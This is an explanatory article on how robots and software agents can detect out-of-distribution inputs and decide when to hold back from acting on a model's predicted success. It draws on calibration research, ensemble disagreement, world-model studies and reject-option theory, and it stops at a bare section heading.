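# Deferring commitment on out-of-distribution inputs: what an agent should do when its model predicts success but may be wrong

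## Why a predicted success may not justify acting

Robots, driverless vehicles and software agents often choose their actions using a predictive model, which has learned from data to forecast the outcome of an action or plan. The model scores the available options, and the agent carries out the one with the best predicted result. This works well as long as the input is in-distribution, meaning that it resembles the training data. On an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which does not resemble that data, the model still returns a forecast in the usual format, often with the usual confidence, although little or nothing in its training supports it. The agent must then act on the forecast or hold back, for example by taking a second look at the scene or asking a human for help.

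Many current systems use a world model, a predictive model that simulates how the environment changes. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) distinguishes it from other predictive models by three properties: its forecasts depend on the chosen action, it can chain them over many steps, and a planner or other component uses them to make decisions. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) describes a common design in which an encoder compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state, a compact list of numbers that should keep whatever matters for the task. A predictor takes the latent state and a candidate action and outputs the next latent state. Feeding each output back in produces a rollout, the sequence of predicted states for one candidate plan. A planner compares many rollouts, executes the first few actions of the best one, and plans again. This basic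 loop does not check whether the training data support the chosen rollout.

### A robot at the edge of a courtyard

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a courtyard or take a safe but slower detour around it. A successful crossing is worth 10, the detour is worth 6, and a failed crossing, in which the robot tips over and drops the parcel, is worth −40. The robot's model predicts that the crossing will succeed, but the surface looks unfamiliar. It is dark and glossy, and might be wet stone, a new coating or ice. Success would leave the robot 4 better off than the detour and failure would leave it 46 worse off, so an overly optimistic prediction can do far more damage than an overly cautious one.

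The model gives a probability of success, but the robot also needs some measure of how far to trust that probability on this surface. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "confidence".

A model's success probabilities can be accurate across many trials and still be wrong for a particular kind of input. The usual standard for these probabilities is calibration, which *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines for robot policies as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, where C is the reported confidence and Y is 1 if the task succeeds. For example, 80% of all trials with a reported confidence of 80% should succeed. A robot could meet this standard over a year of deliveries and still be wrong about every glossy courtyard, if such courtyards were rare and slight underconfidence elsewhere made up the difference. *VLAConf* (2026) reports a similar pattern in one robot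 policy, which kept a high success rate under changed lighting or changed task meaning while its confidence scored badly. This suggests a small number of very confident failures.

Calibration also tends to worsen as conditions change. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) reproduces a 2019 experiment by Ovadia and colleagues that corrupted test images at five levels of severity. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the corruption grew, across several datasets and methods of estimating uncertainty. A useful confidence score would fall along with accuracy in such a test.

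Correcting an agent's average confidence may not help it identify which attempts will fail. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then had a reviewing agent built on the same model estimate the probability that each patch worked. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77% against a true success rate of 22%, and GPT-5.2-Codex's averaged 73% against 35%. Newer models have since replaced both, and the tasks were not chosen for being OOD. Passing GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates through a standard rescaling curve reduced the calibration error to 0.01. But this kind of rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, and a randomly chosen success outranked a randomly chosen failure only 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The corrected estimates were therefore about right on average but nearly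 useless for identifying the patches that would fail.

### Why the errors lean towards success

Several results suggest that forecasts err toward predicting success, so the courtyard robot may not be able to treat the error as noise. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared video rollouts of two-armed robot tasks with the true simulated outcomes. The baseline world model tended to show finished tasks where the grasp had failed. Its predicted success rates were off by 12.92 percentage points on average, compared with 7.08 for the paper's own model. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that its baselines also often overestimated a robot policy's success rate.

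Planning can add to the problem because a planner that keeps the best-scoring of many rollouts is more likely to choose a plan the model overrates than one it underrates. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list this among the reasons why predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. They also describe a hypothetical robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. The latent state loses the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. A delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop. Maes and colleagues may have seen the effect of search in a block-pushing task, where one planner trained only on recorded data solved 12% of trials while the best world model reached 94%. They conjecture that the planner was choosing OOD actions that its own predictor overrated.

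### Chance and ignorance

A model can predict the same probability of success under two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, which more training data cannot remove, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates the first with repeated ruler measurements of a table, which keep varying however many one takes, and the second with a classifier that has learned from 100 dogs and one cat. In the courtyard, a robot that has crossed wet stone a thousand times and occasionally slipped faces mostly aleatoric uncertainty, whereas a robot that has never encountered the surface faces mostly epistemic uncertainty, even if its model outputs the same probability.

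More rollouts from the same model can give a steadier estimate of what that model predicts, but they add no facts about the surface. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) uses this distinction in a procedure that can end in acting, running more rollouts or collecting new data. It prescribes new data when the model predicts an advantage over an alternative that the training data barely cover, because those data cannot confirm the gain.

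A forecast can also omit aleatoric uncertainty entirely. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) points out that a world model trained with squared error predicts the average of the possible futures. If a robot will either get across or fall, the average matches neither outcome and shows no fall. This can happen even on in-distribution inputs, so a rollout that shows no failure is weak evidence of success there too.

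The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate cleanly. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that "irreducible" uncertainty may shrink once someone measures an additional feature. Wet stone and ice may look identical from across the courtyard, and more photographs like these won't distinguish them, but a wheel that tests the grip might. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) goes further and calls the common usage incoherent, because researchers use each term for several different mathematical quantities. It also gives a more practical warning about the word "optimal". An action that minimises expected loss under a model's probabilities is optimal only relative to those probabilities, which may not match reality.

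### Three ways for conditions to shift

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that OOD has no agreed definition. A distribution shift, however, can be defined exactly. Training data follow some joint distribution p(x, y), where x is the model's input and y is what it should predict, and a shift means that the data in use follow a different one. Sinha and colleagues distinguish three cases, with a delivery drone as their main example.

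| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the mix of inputs | p(y given x) | A vision model learned from daytime images and the drone flies at night |
| Label shift | p(y), how common each answer is | p(x given y) | A pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians |
| Concept shift | The relation between x and y | Possibly the inputs themselves | The drone's actuators wear out, so a familiar command produces a different motion |

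The term "label shift" is also used in different ways. It can mean a change in how common the known classes are, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates it with the arrival of a class the model was not trained on.

The glossy courtyard is at least a covariate shift, since its appearance is new to the robot. If it is ordinary stone under odd lighting, the old relation between appearance and grip still holds, and the forecast may well be right. Concept shift is harder to detect because the input can look normal. For example, worn tyres reduce grip on paving the robot crosses every day, but the camera image looks the same. Sinha and colleagues caution that methods for detecting anomalous inputs or estimating predictive uncertainty generally apply only to covariate shifts.

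### Where a particular model is competent

An unfamiliar appearance is therefore a poor guide to whether the robot should trust its prediction. Sinha and colleagues instead start from what they call functional uncertainty, which concerns where a particular model's individual predictions deserve confidence. A prediction can be unreliable even without distribution shift, since a model may do badly on rare inputs that its finite training set barely covered. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a European car may misread a rare European traffic sign because few training images contained it, even though the sign is well within the conditions the car was designed for. The car may also misread a sign that the data covered adequately, if training failed to capture it.

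*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guerin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which its output is correct, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω gives the true answer. Replacing the network will probably change the scope, even if the world and the training data stay the same.

Experiments by Maes and colleagues support this. They altered the appearance of the block-pushing task and measured how often planning still succeeded. Recolouring the background cut the success rate of one world model, LeWorldModel, from 50.8% to 6.0%, and changing the shape of the pusher cut it to 26.0%. But the same change of shape barely affected another model, PLDM, whose success rate went from 50.8% to 52.0%. The new shape was equally unusual for both models, since both had learned from the same data.

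Nobody can directly observe a model's scope when a decision is due, because the true answer is still unknown. A detector, which is a function that scores how far to distrust a prediction, therefore has to rely on a substitute. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that common substitutes don't measure what they are meant to. An input can produce unusual internal features or an unconfident output without coming from a different distribution, and an input from a different distribution can produce ordinary features or a confident output. The concept of functional uncertainty identifies what a detector should measure, but not how to measure it.

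Whether a model is competent also depends on what it is used for. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues argue for a system-level view of OOD data in robotics, which judges a model's error by its effect on the whole robot. In their example, a drone may fail to detect an unfamiliar bird far away at little risk, but failing to detect a nearby tree could cause a crash. By this standard, the courtyard robot has to find out whether the prediction of a safe crossing is correct, but it does not have to identify the surface.

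### Commitment and the available responses

A robot needs more assurance before making a commitment, meaning an action that removes alternatives or is hard to undo. In a repair job described in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), reaching into an empty slot for a spare part wastes a few seconds, while pulling a module from a unit that is still live destroys hardware. The paper's planner therefore allows a reversible action unless some precondition is known to be false, and allows an irreversible one only after verifying every precondition.

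Reversibility comes in degrees. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) considers whether later actions can undo the effects of an action with several possible outcomes, and at what cost. Rolling one metre onto the glossy surface is a small commitment if the robot can back off, but on sloping ice it may commit the robot to the whole crossing. The robot therefore has to predict whether a step is reversible, and that prediction can be wrong for the same reasons as its prediction of success.

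The robot has six broad responses:

- **Proceed:** cross the courtyard as planned.
- **Look again:** gather more evidence about the surface before deciding.
- **Revise the plan:** take the detour, or find another line across.
- **Branch:** start in a way that keeps both routes open, and let what the robot then observes settle which to follow.
- **Fall back:** switch to a prepared behaviour, such as stopping or retreating to ground that is known to be safe.
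- **Ask:** hand the question to a person.

Every response after the first can serve as a deferral by postponing commitment to the crossing, but each has a drawback. A second look takes time and may return the same ambiguous image. The detour gives up 4 whenever the crossing would have worked. A branching plan helps only if the next observation can separate stone from ice and arrives while both routes are still open. A person may be slow to answer, or may get no more from the image than the robot's model did. Even a fallback can create a hazard. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that stops relying on its object detector and lands, with limited sensing, on a busy road.

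Doing nothing does not avoid this problem, because a robot, as they put it, "must always choose an action to take". A robot at the edge of a courtyard can stand still for a minute or so with little consequence. A drone at speed keeps moving while it deliberates, and one missed detection can already make a collision unavoidable. If the courtyard robot waits until the delivery window closes, the attempt ends as an incompletion, which is neither a success nor a safety failure, and the robot receives neither the 10 nor the 6.

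## Choosing a signal that the prediction cannot be trusted

Most detectors use one of five signals to judge whether to trust the courtyard robot's forecast. Four are available before the robot moves: output confidence, distance in feature space, density or reconstruction error, and ensemble disagreement. The fifth, prediction error, is the gap between what the model forecast and what the robot then observed, so it is available only after a step.

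Researchers usually test detectors on a mixture of in-distribution and OOD inputs, using two measures. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen OOD input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Both measure how well the detector separates the two kinds of input, without taking into account whether the model's predictions were correct.

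### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Unfamiliar input is an unreliable sign that a model's prediction is wrong. A robot that stopped for everything unfamiliar would halt at harmless changes, such as fresh paint on the courtyard wall, where its model may still be right. It would also carry out plans that its model gets wrong on ordinary paving, because nothing there is unfamiliar.

The best score for finding errors may also differ from the best score for finding unfamiliar inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on both tasks, using two types of image classifier, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at identifying misclassified images in both types. For OOD images, the best scores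 depended on the type of classifier. In convolutional networks, scores based on the classifier's decision margins worked best when the OOD images resembled the training classes, and scores based on the geometry of the internal features became more competitive as the resemblance weakened. In vision transformers, the best scores mostly measured how poorly a simplified reconstruction of the internal features matched the originals.

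*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the properties of materials, shows a smaller gap of the same kind. Across 264 settings, every detector trained without OOD examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Yet in part of the benchmark, abstaining on the samples a detector rated most anomalous removed large errors somewhat more often than abstaining at random. For an agent deciding whether to act, prediction errors matter more than whether the input is OOD, so OOD detection benchmarks are only an indirect guide to which signal will help.

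### Output confidence

The simplest detector uses the model's own output. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, fₖ(x) for each possible answer k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of them:

MSP(x) = maxₖ exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The detector flags an input when this value falls below a threshold. A common alternative is the energy score, T log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T), where fⱼ(x) is the logit for class j and T is an adjustable constant. Adding the same positive amount to every logit raises the energy score but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the energy score keeps some information about the size of the logits that the softmax discards.

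Output confidence is low when several known answers seem about equally likely. It therefore helps identify ambiguous inputs, but these are not always OOD, and it can miss OOD inputs that are not ambiguous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, documents both problems. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure about them. Confidence scores separated these in-distribution photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 classifiers, the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of OOD images.

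The same happened with text. One language model was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted over 95% of inputs from SNLI and over 92% from QNLI, two outside datasets. SNLI uses the same task with different sentences, so the model may well have been right about many of them. QNLI uses a different task, judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so the model's confident verdicts on it are harder to defend.

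The robot's model is similarly restricted if its only possible outputs are "crosses" and "falls", because the two probabilities must add up to one on any surface. If shiny paving had good grip in the training data, the model may give a high probability of success on ice.

### Distance in feature space

A second approach ignores the answer and looks at the network's internal features, usually the list of numbers e(x) in the layer just before the output. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features lie from the nearest class of training examples:

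d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the training features vary together. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. A world model without classes can use a single average, and a nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the closest stored examples instead of to an average.

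These scores can respond to a strange input even when the output is confident, but only if the network has learned features that distinguish the input from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely.

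Irrelevant features can also mask the useful ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated a particular OOD dataset from the training data, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset worked badly for others, and a designer doesn't know in advance which kind of OOD input the detector will encounter.

These methods have a more basic limitation for robots. Khan and Šiljak (2026) point out in *Nothing to Disagree About* that they score an input by its appearance, and a change in friction does not change the image.

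### Density and reconstruction error

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs and can estimate a density p(x), which should be low where training data are rare. A related method compresses the input or its features, reconstructs them, and measures the error. With features h, their training mean μ, and a matrix P whose columns are the main directions of variation in the training data, the reconstruction is ĥ = PPᵀ(h − μ) + μ and the error is ‖h − ĥ‖. The error is large when h differs from the mean in directions that were nearly constant in training, but it can be small for an OOD input that differs only in the main directions.

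Density describes the training distribution directly, but Li and colleagues argue that this is only half of what is needed to detect OOD inputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are proportional to p(x given OOD) / p(x), and a model of the training data estimates only the denominator. In their example, in-distribution values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2. A perfect model of the training data gives −2 and +2 the same density, although +2 is far more likely to be OOD. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would rank the points correctly, because its density falls steadily from left to right.

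The same conflict appeared in larger models. Deliberately making a density model of ImageNet features less accurate steadily improved its OOD detection. The Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, failed badly as an OOD detector when its training loss was used as the score.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues give one explanation for these failures. Training a classifier only to separate trucks from cars doesn't require it to represent what makes a dog different from either. Its confidence shows how clearly it favors one known label over the others, and its features show whether the input is unusual in ways that mattered for those labels. Neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution. They conclude that neither tuning the score nor improving its formula can remove the remaining errors.

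They also test the usual fixes. Training the model to give uncertain predictions on some OOD examples improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on familiar classes with an altered appearance. Another fix is to add an "anything else" class. A network trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its OOD examples, could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Larger models with more training data did better, but even with the largest, trained on images at internet scale, any detector using the model's features would have an error of over 5%.

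How much this counts against detectors in practice depends on what they are used for. A robot does not need to know which distribution an image came from, and a score that responds to ambiguity or atypical features may still find some wrong forecasts. The results from Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier on misclassified images support this, although such a score would miss a confident error on a surface that resembles ordinary stone. Li and colleagues themselves recommend deciding first whether a system should cope with a change or report it. A delivery robot should usually cope with new lighting, so a detector that stopped it every evening would be unhelpful even if it identified the change correctly.

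Some apparent failures of detection also come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found that a detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, much worse than guessing. The test had labelled memos as OOD even though both the model's training data and the detector's reference data contained them. Removing memos from both datasets and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911. The corrected experiments still support much of the original argument. In 19 settings without this flaw, a simple classifier trained on labelled OOD examples could use the detector's measurements to distinguish OOD inputs from in-distribution ones, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00. No detector without such examples matched it.

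### When OOD detection is learnable

Whether a detector could succeed even with unlimited data is a question for learning theory. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), consider a learner that receives n labelled in-distribution examples and no OOD ones. At test time a fraction α of the inputs is OOD, and the learner's risk is

R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

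where R_in is the average loss on in-distribution inputs and R_out the average loss on OOD inputs. Detection is learnable for a collection of possible situations if one algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as n grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the collection.

If the situations an agent may face are unrestricted, learning to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from in-distribution training data alone is impossible for any non-trivial set of classifiers. In-distribution and OOD inputs can overlap, and when the same input can be either, the training data don't show how often it will be OOD. For example, ice can look exactly like wet stone in a photograph.

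Detection can also fail when in-distribution and OOD inputs do not overlap at all. A finite sample leaves gaps, and the learner may mistake OOD inputs that fall in those gaps for familiar ones. Fang and colleagues prove that for classifiers made from fully connected neural networks, detection in this non-overlapping case is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, since a camera can produce only finitely many combinations of pixels, but the number is so large that the guarantee is probably of little use for a realistic training set.

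If OOD inputs always lie at least a fixed distance τ from in-distribution ones, OOD detection is learnable with a suitable set of classifiers, and a nearest-neighbour method can achieve it under mild conditions. This corresponds to far-OOD detection, where the new inputs differ clearly in both content and style. Fang and colleagues leave near-OOD detection, where the new inputs resemble in-distribution ones, as an open question, and they warn against expecting one detector to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) extends the theory to the usual evaluation measures.

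Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, attribute part of the pessimism to the 2022 definition, which requires a single rate for all situations. They call this uniform learnability. In their non-uniform version, the learner always finishes and reaches the desired accuracy, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the situation. With a gap of τ between the two kinds of input, detection is always non-uniformly learnable, and it is also uniformly learnable if the in-distribution region has a bounded size. Similar results hold without the gap if one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density. But they prove that separation alone, with no guaranteed gap, is not enough even for non-uniform learnability, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

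Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do better than the theory implies because real data have this kind of helpful structure. Their proofs give no way to check whether a particular courtyard has it.

### Results on current benchmarks

A detector's measured error depends heavily on the test images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images that people had mistakenly placed in one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but that belong to none of them. Of 21 detectors tested on eight supervised classifiers, the best pairing had an FPR@95 of 64.4%, so it accepted nearly two thirds of these images as normal. No combination in the paper got below 51%, including those that used models trained on images with text. For the leading supervised methods, the error was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier hand-checked benchmark. Because human labellers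 had already misclassified these images, the figures describe performance on close look-alikes, and a robot's error rate on a typical unfamiliar scene should be lower.

A detector that does well on one model may not do well on another. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) evaluated 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets, using 56 models trained in different ways. Many detectors did well on models trained with a standard procedure but worse on models trained with other procedures. A robot builder who retrains the predictive model should therefore test the detector again, even if the robot's surroundings haven't changed.

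### Ensemble disagreement

The signals so far use a single model. An ensemble consists of several models with different random starting points or samples of the training data, and its disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The reasoning is that models will agree where plentiful data constrain them and diverge where data are thin. If M world models predict next latent states g₁, …, g_M with average ḡ, a simple measure is

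u = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖².

For models that output probabilities, the usual calculation splits the entropy H, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + mutual information

The first term on the right stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information stands for epistemic uncertainty and is zero when all the models give the same probabilities. If five models each put the chance of a safe crossing at 50%, the total uncertainty is high, but none of it comes from disagreement between the models. If some put the chance at 0% and others at 100%, all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement.

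Li and colleagues also object to this signal, because with unlimited in-distribution data the members of the ensemble would stop disagreeing, although OOD inputs would still exist. In one of their experiments, a detector that used epistemic uncertainty got worse as the training set grew.

Robotics researchers nevertheless rely on disagreement because it is available during planning. Among methods that learn from recorded data, MOReL ends a rollout with a penalty once ensemble disagreement marks it as having entered unknown territory, and MOPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the predicted reward. UNISafe, a safety filter, uses disagreement to veto actions. Evidence suggests that disagreement can also help during training. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trained world models for two legged robots, ANYmal-D and Ant, and stopped each training rollout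 when ensemble uncertainty passed a threshold. The models were at least as accurate as those trained with a fixed rollout length, and training on ANYmal-D took roughly 72% less rollout computation. That result is about efficient learning, though, and doesn't show that disagreement remains informative on plans the planner has never tried, which planning requires.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

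*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tests whether disagreement still tracks error late in a rollout. The paper studies the recurrent state space model, a widely used world model that learns from images and is the core of the Dreamer agents. The four simulated control tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and controlling a running cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Each task had five training runs of a million environment steps. The experiments used two versions of the model, one with continuous latent variables and one with categorical ones.

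To every trained model they added an ensemble of five predictors, each forecasting the next latent state, and measured disagreement by how far the five predicted distributions diverged. In each run, they then chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement to represent familiar starts and the ten with the highest to represent unfamiliar ones. From each state they generated ten 50-step rollouts in which the model received no further observations, and ten in which it received every new observation and predicted only one step ahead.

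Latent states have no physical units, so a decoder translated them into body positions. Berger and colleagues ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting positions with the predicted ones. Adding the decoder barely changed the agents' performance.

Without new observations, the error in body position grew after both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low and flat after a familiar start. After an unfamiliar start, it began high but soon fell to the same low level, while the error kept growing. The predicted rewards were systematically higher than the simulator's rewards for the same actions. In the rollouts that received every observation, the predicted rewards were accurate, and the initially large error after an unfamiliar start shrank.

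Berger and colleagues looked for a cause by projecting the latent states onto two dimensions and drawing the direction in which the model moved from each region. They found what they call an attractor effect, in which rollouts from unfamiliar starts bent back towards the paths that dominated the training data. By contrast, when an ensemble worked directly with the positions and speeds of a similar simulated cheetah, its unfamiliar rollouts became unstable and its members continued to disagree strongly, so the failure was at least visible.

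The effect makes sense because disagreement at each step depends on whether the data support a transition from the current latent state, not on whether the real robot would have reached that state. Once a rollout has drifted into states that are well covered by the data, all five predictors agree because they were trained on many similar transitions, even though the rollout no longer describes what the robot's actions would do.

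An agent that learns by practice spends more and more of its time behaving successfully, so the states well covered by its training data include many with high rewards. Berger and colleagues think this likely explains the inflated rewards in their tasks, which give reward continuously. A rollout can therefore start in a state with little training data and end with a confident prediction of success that belongs to a different situation.

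Suppose the courtyard robot plans 50 steps across the glossy surface. Disagreement is 1.0 for the first two steps, and then the latent state drifts towards ordinary paving, where disagreement is 0.1 and past crossings ended in deliveries. The average over the rollout is 0.136, close to the 0.1 of a routine crossing, so a detector that used the average would probably miss the warning. A longer rollout would bring the average even closer to 0.1. Subtracting the average disagreement from the predicted reward would also barely lower the dangerous plan's score. A detector that used the highest value, or only the first few steps, would catch the warning.

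Berger and colleagues chose unfamiliar starting states because the predictors disagreed strongly on them, so the results do not cover unfamiliar states on which the predictors agree from the outset. The evidence for the attractor comes from pictures of the best training run on each task, and they describe it as an observation rather than a definitive finding. The study used only simulated tasks and one type of latent model. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how such models form their latent states. If so, a better uncertainty estimate would not fix it.

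### Prediction error after each step

Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement fails in another way in a different type of world model, DINO-WM, which predicts future features from a fixed image encoder. They used an ensemble of three predictors on Push-T, a task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. One step ahead and under normal conditions, disagreement ranked the physical errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.56, but over a long rollout the correlation fell to near chance.

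They then changed the physics partway through and compared disagreement with the one-step prediction error,

e = ‖ẑ − z‖,

where ẑ is the predicted latent state and z is the encoding of the image that then arrived. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in an identical run without the change.

| Change | True physical error | One-step prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
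| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Unseen shove, at the step when it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the disagreement detector flagged 2% of runs, fewer than the 5% it flagged by mistake under normal conditions. Two steps after the shove, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 of its normal value, although the displaced block was plainly visible. A lighting change that did not affect the physics raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

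Khan and Šiljak traced this to the information the predictors use. Each predictor receives the pusher's velocity as a number but does not use the block's response to earlier pushes, which is where a change in friction would show. Evidence that none of the predictors use cannot make their predictions diverge, so Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more varied ensemble to help. The experiment used one simulated task, and its predictors had much less training than the published model, although the published model also did not use the block's response.

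Prediction error avoids this blind spot because it compares the forecast with what happened. However, chance events and sensor noise can raise it even when the model is sound, and an error in latent space may not correspond to any physical error that matters. Its main drawback is that it comes only after the robot has acted. The robot learns that a surface is slippery by slipping, which is acceptable if it has moved one metre and can back up, but too late if it has fallen. The signal is unavailable during planning because there is no observation yet to compare with the rollout.

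### Matching the signal to the shift

A robot that has to handle several kinds of shift will need more than one signal, and for some shifts no signal is available before it acts.

| Kind of shift | Signal most likely to catch it | When available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lighting or colours, same physics | Feature distance, ensemble disagreement | Before acting | Raises alarms when the forecast may still be right |
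| Object or surface clearly unlike the training data | Feature distance, density or reconstruction error | Before acting | Depends on features that register the difference |
| New object that closely resembles a familiar one | None reliably, unless the detector has learned from examples of it | Before acting | Examples of one look-alike may not help with another |
| No shift, but an ambiguous input | Output confidence | Before acting | Misses confident errors |
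| Unfamiliar state at the start of a plan | Ensemble disagreement over the first few steps | Before acting | Fades as the rollout drifts back to familiar states |
| Familiar appearance, changed physics, such as ice or worn tyres | Prediction error | After a step | The first step may already do harm |
| Sudden outside disturbance, such as a shove | Prediction error | After it happens | Gives no advance warning |
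| Familiar classes in new proportions | A running count of predictions over many inputs | After many inputs | Each input looks normal by itself |

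## Setting the point at which to hold back

A detector gives the agent a score, and the agent needs a threshold above which it holds back. The courtyard robot will detour around harmless paving if the threshold is too low and drive onto ice if it is too high. Choosing the best threshold requires knowing how bad each mistake is and how likely a failure is at each score.

### The threshold implied by the costs

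Chow derived the standard rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give a general version. Let ℓ(y, ŷ) be the loss from answering ŷ when the truth is y, and let ε be the cost of rejecting the input, which means giving no answer. The best available answer has an expected loss of

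r*(x) = min over ŷ of Σ_y p(y given x) ℓ(y, ŷ).

Answering has an expected loss of r*(x) and rejecting has a loss of ε, so the system should reject when r*(x) > ε. If every error has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has a loss of 0, r*(x) is the probability that the best answer is wrong. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that rejection is useful only if ε is low enough. With two possible answers, the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so the system should always answer if ε is greater than 0.5.

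The same comparison works for the courtyard. If q is the probability that the crossing fails, crossing is worth 10(1 − q) − 40q = 10 − 50q on average, and the detour is worth 6. The robot should cross only if q is below 0.08. For a success worth S, an alternative worth D and a failure worth −F, the threshold is

q* = (S − D) / (S + F).

The numerator is what the robot loses by taking a needless detour, and the denominator is the difference between success and failure. If the penalty for tipping over were 400 instead of 40, the threshold would fall to about 1%.

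A designer cannot always measure the harm from a mistake and the harm from holding back in the same units, for example when one is a broken parcel and the other is a few minutes' delay. Franc, Prusa and Voracek consider two alternatives that avoid this comparison. The designer can cap the loss on accepted inputs and accept as many as possible, or fix the share of inputs to accept and minimise the loss on them. The paper proves that both lead to a threshold on expected loss, as in Chow's rule. In either case, the score only has to rank the inputs correctly by risk. Good calibration does not ensure a correct ranking, as the rescaled estimates of Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents showed.

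Chow also showed that the rejection rate at each threshold determines the error rate. Suppose that lowering the threshold on r* from 5% to 4% makes the system reject another 2% of its inputs. Those inputs had an error probability of about 4.5%, so they contributed about 0.09 percentage points of error. Adding up these contributions across thresholds gives the total error rate without any labelled outcomes. But both this calculation and the rule itself work only if the probabilities are correct. With the courtyard's threshold of 8%, a robot whose model estimates a 3% chance of failure on ice will cross, however high the true risk is.

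### Inputs that may be hard or unfamiliar

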